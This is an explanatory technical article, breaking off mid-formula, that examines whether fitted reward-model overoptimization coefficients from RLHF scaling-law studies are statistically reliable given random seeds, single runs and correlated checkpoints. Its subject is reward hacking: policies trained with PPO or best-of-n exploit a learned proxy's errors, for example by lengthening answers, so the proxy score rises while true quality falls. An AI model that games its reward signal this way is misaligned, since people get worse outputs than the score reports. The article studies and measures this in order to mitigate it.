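# Are fitted reward-model overoptimization coefficients statistically meaningful? Random seeds, implementation details and the number of runs

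## What are overoptimization coefficients, and how are they fitted?

Overoptimization coefficients are two fitted constants, α and β, that describe how a language model's quality rises and then falls as it is trained to increase a learned score. They come from the study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests. RLHF requires a score for how good each response is. People are too slow and expensive to score responses throughout a training run, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgement.

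The prediction is imperfect, and training exploits the imperfections. Past some point the score keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse, which is called overoptimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the usual pattern, in which the run looks healthy because training reward keeps climbing, but separate evaluations peak and then decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this rise and fall and found that formulas with only two constants fitted it well.

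### The RLHF pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in three steps. In the first, people write demonstrations of good responses, and developers fine-tune a pretrained language model to imitate them. The resulting model is the initial policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, viewed as a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

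In the second step, people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer. A reward model is typically a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. Only differences between its scores are meaningful, so researchers can set the zero point anywhere.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

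Checking whether the third step improved the policy requires asking people again, and fitting a curve requires precise measurements at many points during training. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by replacing the human labellers with a large, fixed reward model, called the gold reward model. They train a proxy reward model on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then train the policy against the proxy alone. The gold model then scores the policy's responses, which takes some computation but no human labour. This set-up doesn't test whether the gold score matches what people want.

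Interpreting α and β requires knowing the scale of the gold reward. Gao and colleagues shifted the gold scores so that the initial policy averages zero, and rescaled them to unit variance. A gold reward of 2 is therefore two standard deviations of gold score above the initial policy's average.

### KL divergence and d

The horizontal axis of the curve measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

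$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y)},$$

where π(y) is the probability that the trained policy gives to response y. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* illustrates the size of a nat with an example. Suppose you sample from the initial policy until a response falls in some chosen set, and keep that response. The KL divergence of this procedure from the initial policy is minus the logarithm of the set's probability. Restricting a model to one-twentieth of its own output therefore gives a KL divergence of log 20, about 3 nats, and 10 nats corresponds to keeping one response in 22,000.

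The fitted formulas use the square root of this quantity, d = √KL. For small changes in the policy, KL behaves like a squared distance (doubling the change roughly quadruples KL), so d behaves like an ordinary distance. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL grew approximately quadratically with training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

### Best-of-n and PPO

The simplest way to optimize against a proxy involves no policy training at all. In best-of-n sampling you draw n responses to a prompt and keep the one the proxy scores highest. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) treats the procedure as a mildly optimized policy and gives its divergence from the initial policy in closed form:

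$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL divergence is 5.9 nats (d of about 2.4) at n = 1,000 and 10 nats (d of about 3.2) at n = 60,000. Increasing n sixtyfold adds less than one unit of d, so best-of-n is suitable only for light optimization.

Most published curves for reinforcement learning come from policies trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each iteration, the current policy generates a batch of responses and the proxy scores them. A second network, the value function, predicts the reward. The difference between the actual and predicted reward gives the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action did than expected. For a language model, an action is the choice of a token (a word or piece of a word). The update makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely.

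PPO takes several small steps on each batch, so the policy drifts away from the version that generated the responses. The algorithm tracks this drift with the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability under that earlier version. Ratio clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band. The conference version of the 2022 study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), lists a clipping parameter of 0.2, which gives a band from 0.8 to 1.2.

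Clipping limits how fast the policy moves but sets no fixed limit on how far it ends up from the initial policy. To limit that distance, many developers add a KL penalty, which subtracts more from the reward the further the policy moves from the initial one. Ouyang and colleagues applied it at every token to reduce overoptimization. Like many papers, theirs uses β for the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the fitted β discussed here. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in nearly all their reinforcement learning runs.

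### What a seed controls

All of these stages involve random choices, and a seed is the number that initialises them. When developers train the initial policy, the seed fixes the order of the demonstrations. For the reward model, it fixes the order of the comparisons and the starting weights of the new scoring layer. In PPO, it fixes the order of the prompts, every sampled response, and the division of each batch into smaller ones. It may also fix the starting weights of the value function, although some developers, including Ouyang and colleagues, copy those from the reward model.

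In best-of-n with an already trained reward model, the seed only affects which responses are sampled, and averaging over many prompts shrinks this effect. In PPO, the seed also affects training, because the responses sampled in an early batch change the policy that generates the next one. Two runs with the same settings but different seeds therefore produce different policies, each with its own gold reward curve.

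Changing the PPO seed also does not change the earlier stages. Ten PPO runs against one proxy all share the effects of that proxy's own seed, so the spread among them misses part of the variation that repeating the whole pipeline would show.

### The two formulas

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that gold reward R follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning

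$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Dividing both sides by d gives the gold reward per unit of distance, which shows what the constants do. For best-of-n, this rate starts at α and falls by β with each further unit of d. For reinforcement learning, it equals α at d = 1 and falls by β each time d grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). So α sets how much early optimization raises the gold reward, and β sets how quickly that benefit shrinks. Because β multiplies d in one formula and log d in the other, β values from best-of-n and PPO are not comparable.

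In the reinforcement learning formula α is not quite the initial slope, though people tend to think of it that way. It is the gold reward at d = 1, one nat from the start. The slope at the origin itself is infinite, and Gao and colleagues say that the formula probably fails there. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which has a finite slope but extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power, d(α − βd^γ), which needs a third constant. Their best fits put γ close to zero, and in that limit a power law turns into the logarithmic formula. (With γ = 1 the same expression is the best-of-n formula, so the two laws are fairly close relatives.)

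Gao and colleagues also interpreted each constant. If a proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting responses with a high proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. When the variances are equal, gold reward rises half as much as proxy reward. This kind of noise slows the rise in gold reward but never makes it fall. Since proxy reward grows roughly linearly with d, they attributed the difference between its slope and α to this noise.

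The 2022 paper attributes the descent, and with it most of β, to the proxy failing on responses unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy learns that longer is better, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after length has stopped helping. On this reading, a smaller β means a more robust reward model. This is plausible, but the paper offers it as an expectation and includes no experiment that separates the two causes. The 2023 version by Gao and colleagues keeps the passage on α and drops the one on β.

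### Where the curves peak

Each formula implies a distance at which gold reward is highest, and this predicted peak is what most people want to know. For reinforcement learning, write R = αd − βd log d. The slope is α − β log d − β, and setting it to zero gives

$$d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right), \qquad R^* = \beta d^*.$$

To find the height, we substitute log d* = α/β − 1 into the formula, which leaves only β in the bracket. The point is a maximum whenever β is positive.

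For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(Anyone checking this against the original should know that Gao and colleagues caption a plot of maximum best-of-n scores with α/2β. That expression is the location of the peak, and the height is α²/4β.)

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1.0 and β = 0.30 in the reinforcement learning formula. Gold reward rises quickly at first, to 1.0 at d = 1 and 1.6 at d = 2. It then rises more slowly, to 2.6 at d = 5 and a maximum of about 3.1 at d ≈ 10.3, where KL is about 106 nats. Past the maximum, gold reward falls slowly at first, to 2.8 at d = 15 and 2.0 at d = 20. By d = 28 it is back to zero, and the policy is no better than before training. The curve is very flat near its maximum, with gold reward staying within 0.1 of the peak from d = 8 to d = 13, while KL rises from 64 to 169 nats.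 Best-of-n could not get near this peak in practice, because a KL of 106 nats would take more than 10^46 samples per prompt.

### Fitting the constants

The formulas look curved, but they are linear in α and β. The reinforcement learning formula says that R is α times one known quantity, d, minus β times another known quantity, d log d. Anyone with a list of measured points (dᵢ, Rᵢ) can therefore use ordinary least squares, choosing the α and β that minimise

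$$\sum_i \left(R_i - \alpha d_i + \beta d_i \log d_i\right)^2.$$

For best-of-n, d² replaces d log d. Neither fit has an intercept, because the curve must be zero at the starting policy. The best-fitting coefficients are unique if the points include at least two different positive values of d, and they can be computed directly, without a starting guess or a search.

Two points are enough to do it by hand. On the invented curve, R/d is 0.792 at d = 2 and 0.309 at d = 10. Between them log d rises by 1.609 and R/d falls by 0.483, and the quotient is β = 0.30. Adding back 0.30 × log 2 to the value at d = 2 gives α = 1.0. Real measurements scatter around the curve, and the additional points serve to average the scatter out. (Plotting R/d against log d should give a straight line, which is a handy check by eye. Fitting that line by least squares is a slightly different procedure, though, since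 it gives the points at small d much more weight.)

The points on a PPO curve are usually checkpoints of one policy at different steps of a single training run. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues used an estimator that computes the scores for every n up to the maximum from one pool of samples. Either way, all the points come from one training run or one pool, so a fit to thirty of them may look like it rests on more independent evidence than it does.

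### What people use the numbers for

One use of the coefficients is to compare reward models. Gao and colleagues reported that α and β for best-of-n change smoothly with the size of the proxy, and that for reinforcement learning they could hold α fixed across sizes and vary only β. If that holds generally, β alone is enough to rank proxies by how well they withstand optimization.

The predicted peak can also help decide when to stop optimizing. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) describe keeping any trained policy within a KL budget fixed in advance as a consensus recipe. They propose a law for setting that budget from the amount of preference data, in which it should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The 2022 study also varied the amount of data, but found no equally clean trend for α and β.

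Smooth trends in the coefficients would also allow a developer to fit them on small proxies and predict the gold reward from optimizing against a larger one before doing the run. Gao and colleagues also used the coefficients to estimate how much retraining the reward model during optimization would add to the gold reward. If α and β stay constant from round to round and the distances add up, splitting a run of length d into k equal rounds adds βd log k to the final gold reward. With the invented values, two rounds of d = 5 would reach 5.2, while one run to d = 10 reaches 3.1. They presented this result as a consequence of simplifying assumptions that still needed testing.

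Researchers have also applied the formula beyond PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits it to methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. It reports that the formula has half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in KL. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the widening gap between proxy and true reward as following "predictable functional forms".

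Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) are more cautious in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, where they call their own scaling fits descriptive. They compute intervals by resampling the pairwise matches used to rate their policies. These intervals cover noise in the ratings of existing policies, but not how much the results would vary between training runs.

People treat α and β as properties of a reward model or a training recipe, but a fit to one run describes only that run, with its particular seed and code. For reinforcement learning, the predicted peak depends on the exponential of α/β, which magnifies small errors. Are the two coefficients precise enough to rank reward models, set a KL budget or forecast a larger run?

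## What evidence stands behind the published coefficients?

The best-known values of α and β come from Gao and colleagues, whose 2022 paper doesn't state how many PPO runs each value is based on. Some later researchers repeated their runs with new seeds but plotted the curves without fitting them. Others fitted formulas to what looks like one run per setting. Hardly any of the six studies discussed here repeated policy training and also fitted coefficients.

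### The original experiments

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues used Ouyang and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always choosing the response with the higher gold score as the winner, and set 10,000 pairs aside for validation. (They had also tried drawing the winner at random, with odds that depended on the scores, but the results were noisier.) They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against them. They mostly kept the default PPO settings and warn that other settings might produce different trends.

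The best-of-n experiments covered every combination of proxy size and amount of training data. According to the caption of one plot, which compares validation loss with gold reward at n = 1,000, most of the points are averages over multiple seeds. The caption doesn't include the number of seeds or the spread among them. There is no such note for PPO, and the passage on policy size refers to "the 6B policy run" in the singular, which suggests one run per setting. The text includes no intervals for α or β under either method.

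The smooth trends are some evidence, and probably the best, that the 2022 coefficients measure something real. Each proxy is a separately trained model, so if its β carried a large random error, the values would jump about instead of falling steadily as the proxies get larger. For PPO, though, the clean trend appeared only after Gao and colleagues fixed α across all proxy sizes and fitted β alone.

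Fixing α makes the estimate of β much more stable, regardless of the runs themselves. When a fit estimates both constants, their errors are correlated, because a steeper start combined with a faster decline gives nearly the same curve. With ten measurements at d = 1, 2, ..., 10 and equal, independent errors, fixing α at its true value cuts the standard error of β by a factor of about six. This gain in precision is legitimate if all the proxies share one α, and Gao and colleagues describe α as nearly independent of proxy size. But they don't report how much worse the fits became when they fixed it. If the early gain in gold reward also varies from seed to seed, fixing α shifts that variation into the estimate of β.

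The paper also leaves out two reward models. Both had fewer than 3 million parameters, predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance, and fell off the trend. A footnote discloses the exclusion, which is defensible because a proxy that has learned almost nothing gives the policy almost nothing to optimize. But the smooth trend therefore holds only for proxies above some minimum competence, and being "off-trend" is a risky reason to drop points from a plot meant to show a trend. Proxies of every size also stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

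Above that threshold more data helped, but α and β changed less regularly with data than with proxy size. This was true even for best-of-n, where Gao and colleagues had averaged the coefficients over several proxy sizes. Without a spread for each coefficient, readers cannot tell whether the irregularity is noise or a real feature of how α and β depend on data.

Each curve is smooth partly because it is averaged over prompts. Gao and colleagues print the best-of-n answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score is "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it is a sentence about a tornado, which scores −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it is a pothole, which scores 0.55. These gold scores don't rise and fall smoothly, but the average of many such sequences does. With enough prompts, the curve for any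 one trained policy will look smooth, but averaging over prompts doesn't reduce the differences between trained policies.

### A prediction made in advance

The best evidence for any of the formulas comes from a test of the best-of-n formula, R = d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold rewards well. Researchers often choose a curve after seeing all the data and then report how well it fits, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

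The test increased n sixtyfold but extended d by only about 30%, so it was less severe than it might seem. The prediction was about the shape of the curve for given proxies, so its success doesn't show that retraining a proxy with a new seed would give the same α and β. Best-of-n also involves no policy training, the stage where a seed can affect the results most.

The evidence is weaker for PPO. Gao and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the low-KL part of each curve, compared its extrapolation with the rest, and presented the results as a check on the formula. But they had chosen the formula by experimenting with the full set of curves, and they claim an advance prediction only for best-of-n. They also rejected a rival formula partly because it extrapolated less well. Because they chose the formula partly for how well it extrapolated on these curves, we should expect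 it to do well when they test it on the same curves.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also describes attempts to model the proxy score, but reports no satisfactory formula. Proxy reward looks almost straight when plotted against d, but a straight line fitted poorly, and extrapolations were too low at high KL. The gold score was therefore easier to predict than the proxy score, even though it is not optimized directly.

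### Rival curves

Gao and colleagues had sensible reasons for rejecting the log(1 + d) and power-law formulas, but they state those reasons briefly in an appendix, without error figures for the competing fits. They also considered replacing the 1 in log(1 + d) with a third fitted constant.

Formulas that fit the same data almost equally well can make very different predictions. This example uses ten noiseless points, at d = 1, 2, ..., 10, on the invented curve from the previous section (α = 1.0, β = 0.30). Fitting three formulas to these points by least squares gives the following results.

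| Formula fitted | R² | Predicted peak (d) | Predicted gold reward at d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d(α − β log d), the true curve | 1.000 | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| d(α − β log(1 + d)) | 0.997 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| d(α − βd), the best-of-n form | 0.95 | 8.1 | −3.7 |

R² is the share of the variation in the points that the fitted curve accounts for. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) lowers R² by only 0.003, a difference that even a little measurement noise would hide, but it moves the predicted peak from 106 nats to 89. The best-of-n form puts the peak at 65 nats. Its R² is still one that many people would accept, although it predicts a collapse at d = 20, where the true curve is well above zero. The fitted α also changes, from 1.00 with log d to 1.16 with log(1 + d) and 0.77 with the best-of-n form, so a value of α means little without its formula.

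A similar ambiguity appears in real data from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which covers three training objectives, three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and seven strengths of KL penalty. The reinforcement learning formula fit clearly better than a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula. The quadratic in KL was a weak competitor because, without a constant term, it starts out flat as a function of d, while measured quality climbs steeply from the beginning. A quadratic in d without a constant term is the best-of-n formula. (Win rates, unlike recentred gold rewards, aren't zero at the starting policy, so these fits presumably need some baseline.) For these methods, the evidence favours a hump-shaped curve in d, but it doesn't favour the logarithmic formula over the quadratic in d.

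Unlike the points on a PPO curve, the points in those fits come from separate training runs. Each objective and size has seven finished policies, one per penalty strength, so the scatter around the curve includes some between-run variation. But the penalty also changes from point to point, so the scatter mixes the effect of the seed with any effect of the penalty that d doesn't capture. Seven points are also few for estimating scatter, since fitting α and β uses up two degrees of freedom. A second version of the plots adds four intermediate checkpoints but no more runs. The description of the experiments doesn't mention repeats with new seeds.

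### Repeated runs without coefficients

The rise and subsequent fall in gold-model score has been replicated. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the 2022 experiment with openly available models: a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They averaged their best-of-n curves over five seeds and their PPO curves for different amounts of reward-model data over three runs, and reported standard deviations for both. The trends resembled those of the 2022 paper, so overoptimization is clearly not limited to one run or one company's models.

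Overoptimization was hard to see in best-of-n. Coste and colleagues stopped at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, because generating and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours. They flipped a quarter of the preference labels to make overoptimization visible within that range. Because β describes the bend in the curve, it can't be estimated well from a curve that barely turns over in the measured range.

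They didn't fit α or β to any of this. They were studying ensembles, which combine the scores of several proxies so that the policy can't exploit the errors of one. For each ensemble they trained five proxies on identical data with identical settings, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. An audit of α and β needs this same comparison. The validation losses of the five 44-million-parameter proxies differed only slightly, yet the proxy with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Fitted separately, these proxies would have noticeably different values of β, although a table of coefficients would list them all under the same size and amount of data.

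Coste and colleagues repeated the policy runs less. They averaged the main PPO comparison over three PPO seeds and used a single seed for most of the other PPO plots "due to the low variance observed". That judgement calls for some caution because they made the three-seed comparison with a KL penalty, choosing for each method the penalty that gave the best final performance. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point and may well keep the runs close to each other. The comparison without a penalty, which is closer to the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues, used one PPO seed, although its single-proxy curve is an average over the five proxies.

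Three runs also give a poor estimate of spread. If outcomes are normally distributed, the standard deviation calculated from three runs is less than half the true value more than a fifth of the time.

Win rates in the same paper vary a fair amount with the proxy's seed. Coste and colleagues compared the policy from one kind of ensemble with the policy from each of five single proxies. With best-of-n and clean labels, the ensemble won 57.2% of comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points across the five proxies. With PPO it won 60.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points even after averaging over the three PPO seeds. The same five proxies therefore produced nearly four times as much spread under PPO as under best-of-n. This spread in final win rates can't be converted into an error on β, but it is a reason not to assume that the reassuring best-of-n results also hold for PPO.

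A fit to these PPO curves would also have a different horizontal axis from the original. Coste and colleagues estimated KL as the average of half the squared log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities, because the usual estimator, the average log-ratio, is noisy and can be negative. The squared version agrees with the true divergence only when the policies are close, and the paper's plots extend to 150 nats. Two groups could therefore train identical policies but publish different coefficients because they measured d differently.

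Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, also ran three seeds per method. They compared PPO against a single proxy, an ensemble of three proxies, and one proxy with three scoring layers, which needs much less compute than the full ensemble. The policy and the proxy had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model 6.7 billion. With the single proxy, gold reward again rose and then fell as KL increased. The three-layer proxy did about as well as the full ensemble. The paper reports averaged curves and no fitted coefficients. An average over three seeds is enough to show that one method declines and another doesn't, but measuring how much β varies would require the three separate curves.

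### Fits across trained models

Two studies from 2026 fit formulas to summaries of many trained models, so each point in the regression is a model rather than a checkpoint on one policy's curve. Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n achieved with each proxy, with n up to 8,192. They then examined how this peak grows with M, the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data, which ranged from 600 to 300,000. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion.

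Their theory predicts that the peak grows with √log M. They fitted a + b√log M and three rival two-constant forms to ten proxies in each setting. For the smallest proxies with noise-free labels, R² was 0.992 for √log M, 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. These results are strong evidence against √M and M, but they don't distinguish √log M from log M, and ten points over this range could hardly do so. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, so √log M is nearly linear in log M. Regressing √log M on log M at ten values of M spaced as theirs were gives an R² of about 0.998. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxies.

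Aouad and colleagues also report paired t-tests between the formulas, with p-values as small as 4 × 10⁻³⁰, but they don't say what the pairs are. The pairs are presumably the 128 evaluation prompts, because a p-value that small would require an average difference of about 15 standard errors with 128 pairs, compared with nearly 5,000 if there were only ten pairs, one per proxy. If so, the tests show that the preference for one formula would probably persist on new prompts with the same ten proxies, but they don't show what would happen if someone trained the proxies again.

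The ten proxies may not come from ten independent training runs either. Each run made a single pass through the comparisons, in a fixed order and at a constant learning rate, so a proxy trained on 4,800 comparisons is equivalent to an early checkpoint of the proxy trained on 300,000. The caption to one plot does call four of the proxies checkpoints. If all ten come from one run, they share its starting weights and data order, and a lucky or unlucky start would raise or lower several points together.

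Instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning, Aouad and colleagues took 8,192 responses from the initial policy for each prompt and weighted each in proportion to exp(βr̂), where r̂ is the response's proxy score and β here sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. With infinitely many samples, this would give the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It's a reasonable idealisation, and the results are repeatable and take little compute. But reweighting can't produce a response that the initial policy didn't, and because the 8,192 samples start with equal weights, the KL divergence can't exceed log 8,192, about 9 nats. PPO curves extend to 100 nats and beyond, along a path that depends on the seed. The close fits therefore don't show how variable PPO would be, and Aouad and colleagues list policy training among the things still to test.

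Raychev and colleagues trained policies in a study of judges that give their verdicts in text. They used online direct preference optimization, which updates the policy on pairs of its own responses after a judge picks the better one. They compared judges that answer immediately with judges that write out their reasoning first, and rated the policies on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Their regression predicts a policy's rating from the policy's size, the judge's size and the type of judge. It has six coefficients and 16 data points, and its R² is 95.2% when the outcome is the average rating of each run's five best checkpoints.

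That R² is less impressive than it looks. Adjusting for the number of coefficients lowers it to about 93%. The regression also lets both size effects differ between the two types of judge, which makes it equivalent to two separate regressions, each with three coefficients and eight points. In each set of eight, the policy's size varies across four points, with the judge fixed at 4 billion parameters, and the judge's size varies across five, with the policy fixed at 4 billion. One point belongs to both groups. Each slope is therefore based on four or five policies, each from a single training run.

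Ratings within those runs could move a lot over a short time. In one comparison, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge was 163 points behind its rival at step 450 and 41 points ahead at step 460. That swing of about 200 points is larger than the average gap in peak rating between the two types of judge, which was 126, though the comparison is only rough because the ratings come from separately fitted pools. Averaging the five best checkpoints reduces this kind of noise but not the differences between runs, because all five checkpoints come from the same run.

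Raychev and colleagues state that the regression includes no uncertainty from independent seeds. They also decided not to use their earlier fits of rating against KL as evidence, and left them in the project's archive. The stored KL values had been smoothed and otherwise processed in ways they could no longer fully reconstruct, and some were negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. Because d is also measured, errors in it affect α and β, just as errors in gold reward do.

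| Study | What it fits | Independent runs per setting | Uncertainty given | Test beyond the fitted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | α and β, for best-of-n and PPO | PPO: not stated. Best-of-n: several seeds for most points in one plot | None for α or β | Advance prediction for best-of-n, extrapolation for PPO |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | α and β, on win rates | One policy per penalty strength, no repeats described | None given with the fits | None given with the fits |
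| Coste and colleagues | Nothing | Five proxies; three PPO seeds in the main comparison, one in most others | Standard deviation of the curves | Not applicable |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Nothing | Three seeds | Averaged curves | Not applicable |
| Aouad and colleagues | Peak gold reward against amount of data | Apparently one proxy training, no policy training | Paired tests, presumably over prompts | None described |
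| Raychev and colleagues | Rating against policy and judge size | One | Resampled matches, none for the coefficients | None |

### What a high R² shows

A high R² for a single PPO run is evidence that the formula can roughly fit the shape of that run's curve, and that the noise in measuring gold reward is small compared with the reward's total rise and fall. Both matter to someone who wants to summarise a curve they already have. If R² were low, there would be no point in discussing α and β further.

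It's easy to get a high value, however. Gold reward changes gradually during training, and almost any formula with two free constants and a hump will follow a gradual rise and fall. The best-of-n form achieved 0.95 on the invented PPO curve above, with the wrong shape and the wrong peak. Some software would have reported an even higher figure. The formulas have no intercept, and for such fits many statistical packages measure variation from zero instead of from the average. By that definition the same wrong curve, fitted to the same ten points, has an R² of 0.996. Anyone comparing values between papers needs to know which definition each one used. (A plot of the errors against d is more informative than either. In this example the fitted curve is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, a pattern that noise would rarely produce.)

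More checkpoints from the same run add little information, because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training history. R² also gives no information about how additional runs would have turned out. The scatter around the curve reflects some of the differences between training runs when the points come from separately trained models, as in the direct-alignment fits, but none when they all come from one run.

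Suppose two PPO runs differ only in their seed and each follows the formula exactly. One has α = 1.0 and β = 0.30, the other α = 1.0 and β = 0.35. Both fits have an R² of 1, and by the usual formulas the standard errors of their coefficients are zero. Yet the first run peaks at a KL of 106 nats and the second at 41. A developer who had only the first run would see a perfect fit and set a KL budget more than twice the KL at which the second run peaks.

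## How does variation between runs become error in the coefficients?

A developer who fits β to one run usually wants to know the average β that the same recipe would give over many runs with new seeds. The fitted value can differ from that average because the gold rewards contain measurement noise and because the run differs from other runs of the recipe. More checkpoints and prompts reduce the measurement noise, but only more runs average out the differences between runs. The calculations below continue the invented example with α = 1.0 and β = 0.30, and their noise levels and run results are also invented.

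### Noise within a run and variation between runs

Each measured gold reward is an average over a finite number of prompts and sampled responses. On a scale with unit variance, like the one Gao and colleagues used, the standard error of this average is about 0.1 with one response to each of 100 prompts, and about 0.03 with 1,000 prompts. More evaluation can make this within-run noise arbitrarily small.

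To include between-run variance as well, we can give each run its own coefficients. For run i at checkpoint j,

$$R_{ij} = \alpha_i d_{ij} - \beta_i d_{ij}\log d_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where ε is the measurement noise, with standard deviation σ_w, and the β_i scatter around the recipe's average β with standard deviation σ_b. Suppose someone fits β separately to k runs, with m checkpoints in each, and averages the k results. If all the errors are independent, the variance of that average is roughly

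$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\beta) \approx \frac{c\,\sigma_w^2}{k\,m} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{k}.$$

The constant c depends on where the checkpoints lie along d. The number of checkpoints appears only in the first term, so adding checkpoints cannot reduce the variance below σ_b²/k.

If σ_w = 0.1, σ_b = 0.03 (a tenth of β) and the checkpoints are at d = 1, 2, ..., 10, then c is about 0.24, and the average β from three runs has a standard error of 0.019. With a hundred checkpoints per run instead of ten, the same three runs would lower it only to 0.018, and with infinitely many, to 0.017. Ten runs with ten checkpoints each would lower it to 0.011, using a third as many measurements as three runs with a hundred checkpoints.

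Even σ_b²/k is too optimistic if the runs have something in common. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the variance of an average of k results that each have variance v and an average correlation ρ with one another:

$$\frac{v}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,v.$$

As k grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches ρv. With ρ = 0.5, averaging an unlimited number of runs is only as precise as averaging two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar limit when training models on five supervised learning tasks, such as image classification. Averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in their starting weights was, at best, about as precise as averaging two runs in which everything varied, including the hyperparameter search. When they varied everything except that search, the average was about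 as precise as that of 2 to 100 fully varied runs, depending on the task.

The formula applies to any average, so it also covers reinforcement learning, which these experiments did not use. PPO runs against a single proxy are correlated in this way, so a developer who wants to know about proxies of a given size and amount of training data in general has to retrain the proxy as well as rerun PPO. Evaluating every run on the same prompts also introduces a shared error, although subtracting the initial policy's score on those prompts removes part of it.

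### Checkpoints are not replicates

Counting checkpoints as independent evidence is a mistake that biologists call pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes it as confusing the number of data points with the number of independent samples. In his example, an experimenter measures each of two rats ten times, and the true population mean is 50. Treating the 20 values as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the population mean of 32.9 to 40.2, which is narrow and excludes the true mean. Averaging each rat's ten values first and using only the two averages gives an interval of −46.3 to 119.4. This interval is nearly useless, but it accurately reflects how little two rats can show about rats in general. Measuring the same two rats more often would narrow the first interval further but leave the second about as wide.

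Lazic defines the experimental unit as the smallest thing that an experimenter can assign at random to a treatment. In an overoptimization study, that unit is the training run, however many checkpoints it contains, because a developer who compares two proxies chooses a proxy and a seed for the whole run. Counting checkpoints as independent units is pseudoreplication, a mistake that is common even in fields that have known about it for decades. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020) report in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* that more than half of published experiments in some areas of biology contain it.

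Whether variation between runs matters depends on what someone wants to learn. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* makes this point about repeated measurements of one mouse, which raise the rate of false positives if the experiment is meant to reveal something about other mice. A developer who wants to pick the best checkpoint from a finished run doesn't need to generalise to other runs, so a curve through that run's checkpoints is a reasonable tool. Ranking proxies or setting a KL budget for the next run does require generalising.

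Even about their own run, checkpoints carry less information than their number suggests. Because neighbours share training history and usually evaluation prompts, if one lies above the fitted curve, the next probably does too. The usual measure of this is the lag-one correlation ρ, the correlation between each error and the next. When the correlation fades geometrically with distance, n measurements determine an average about as precisely as

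$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

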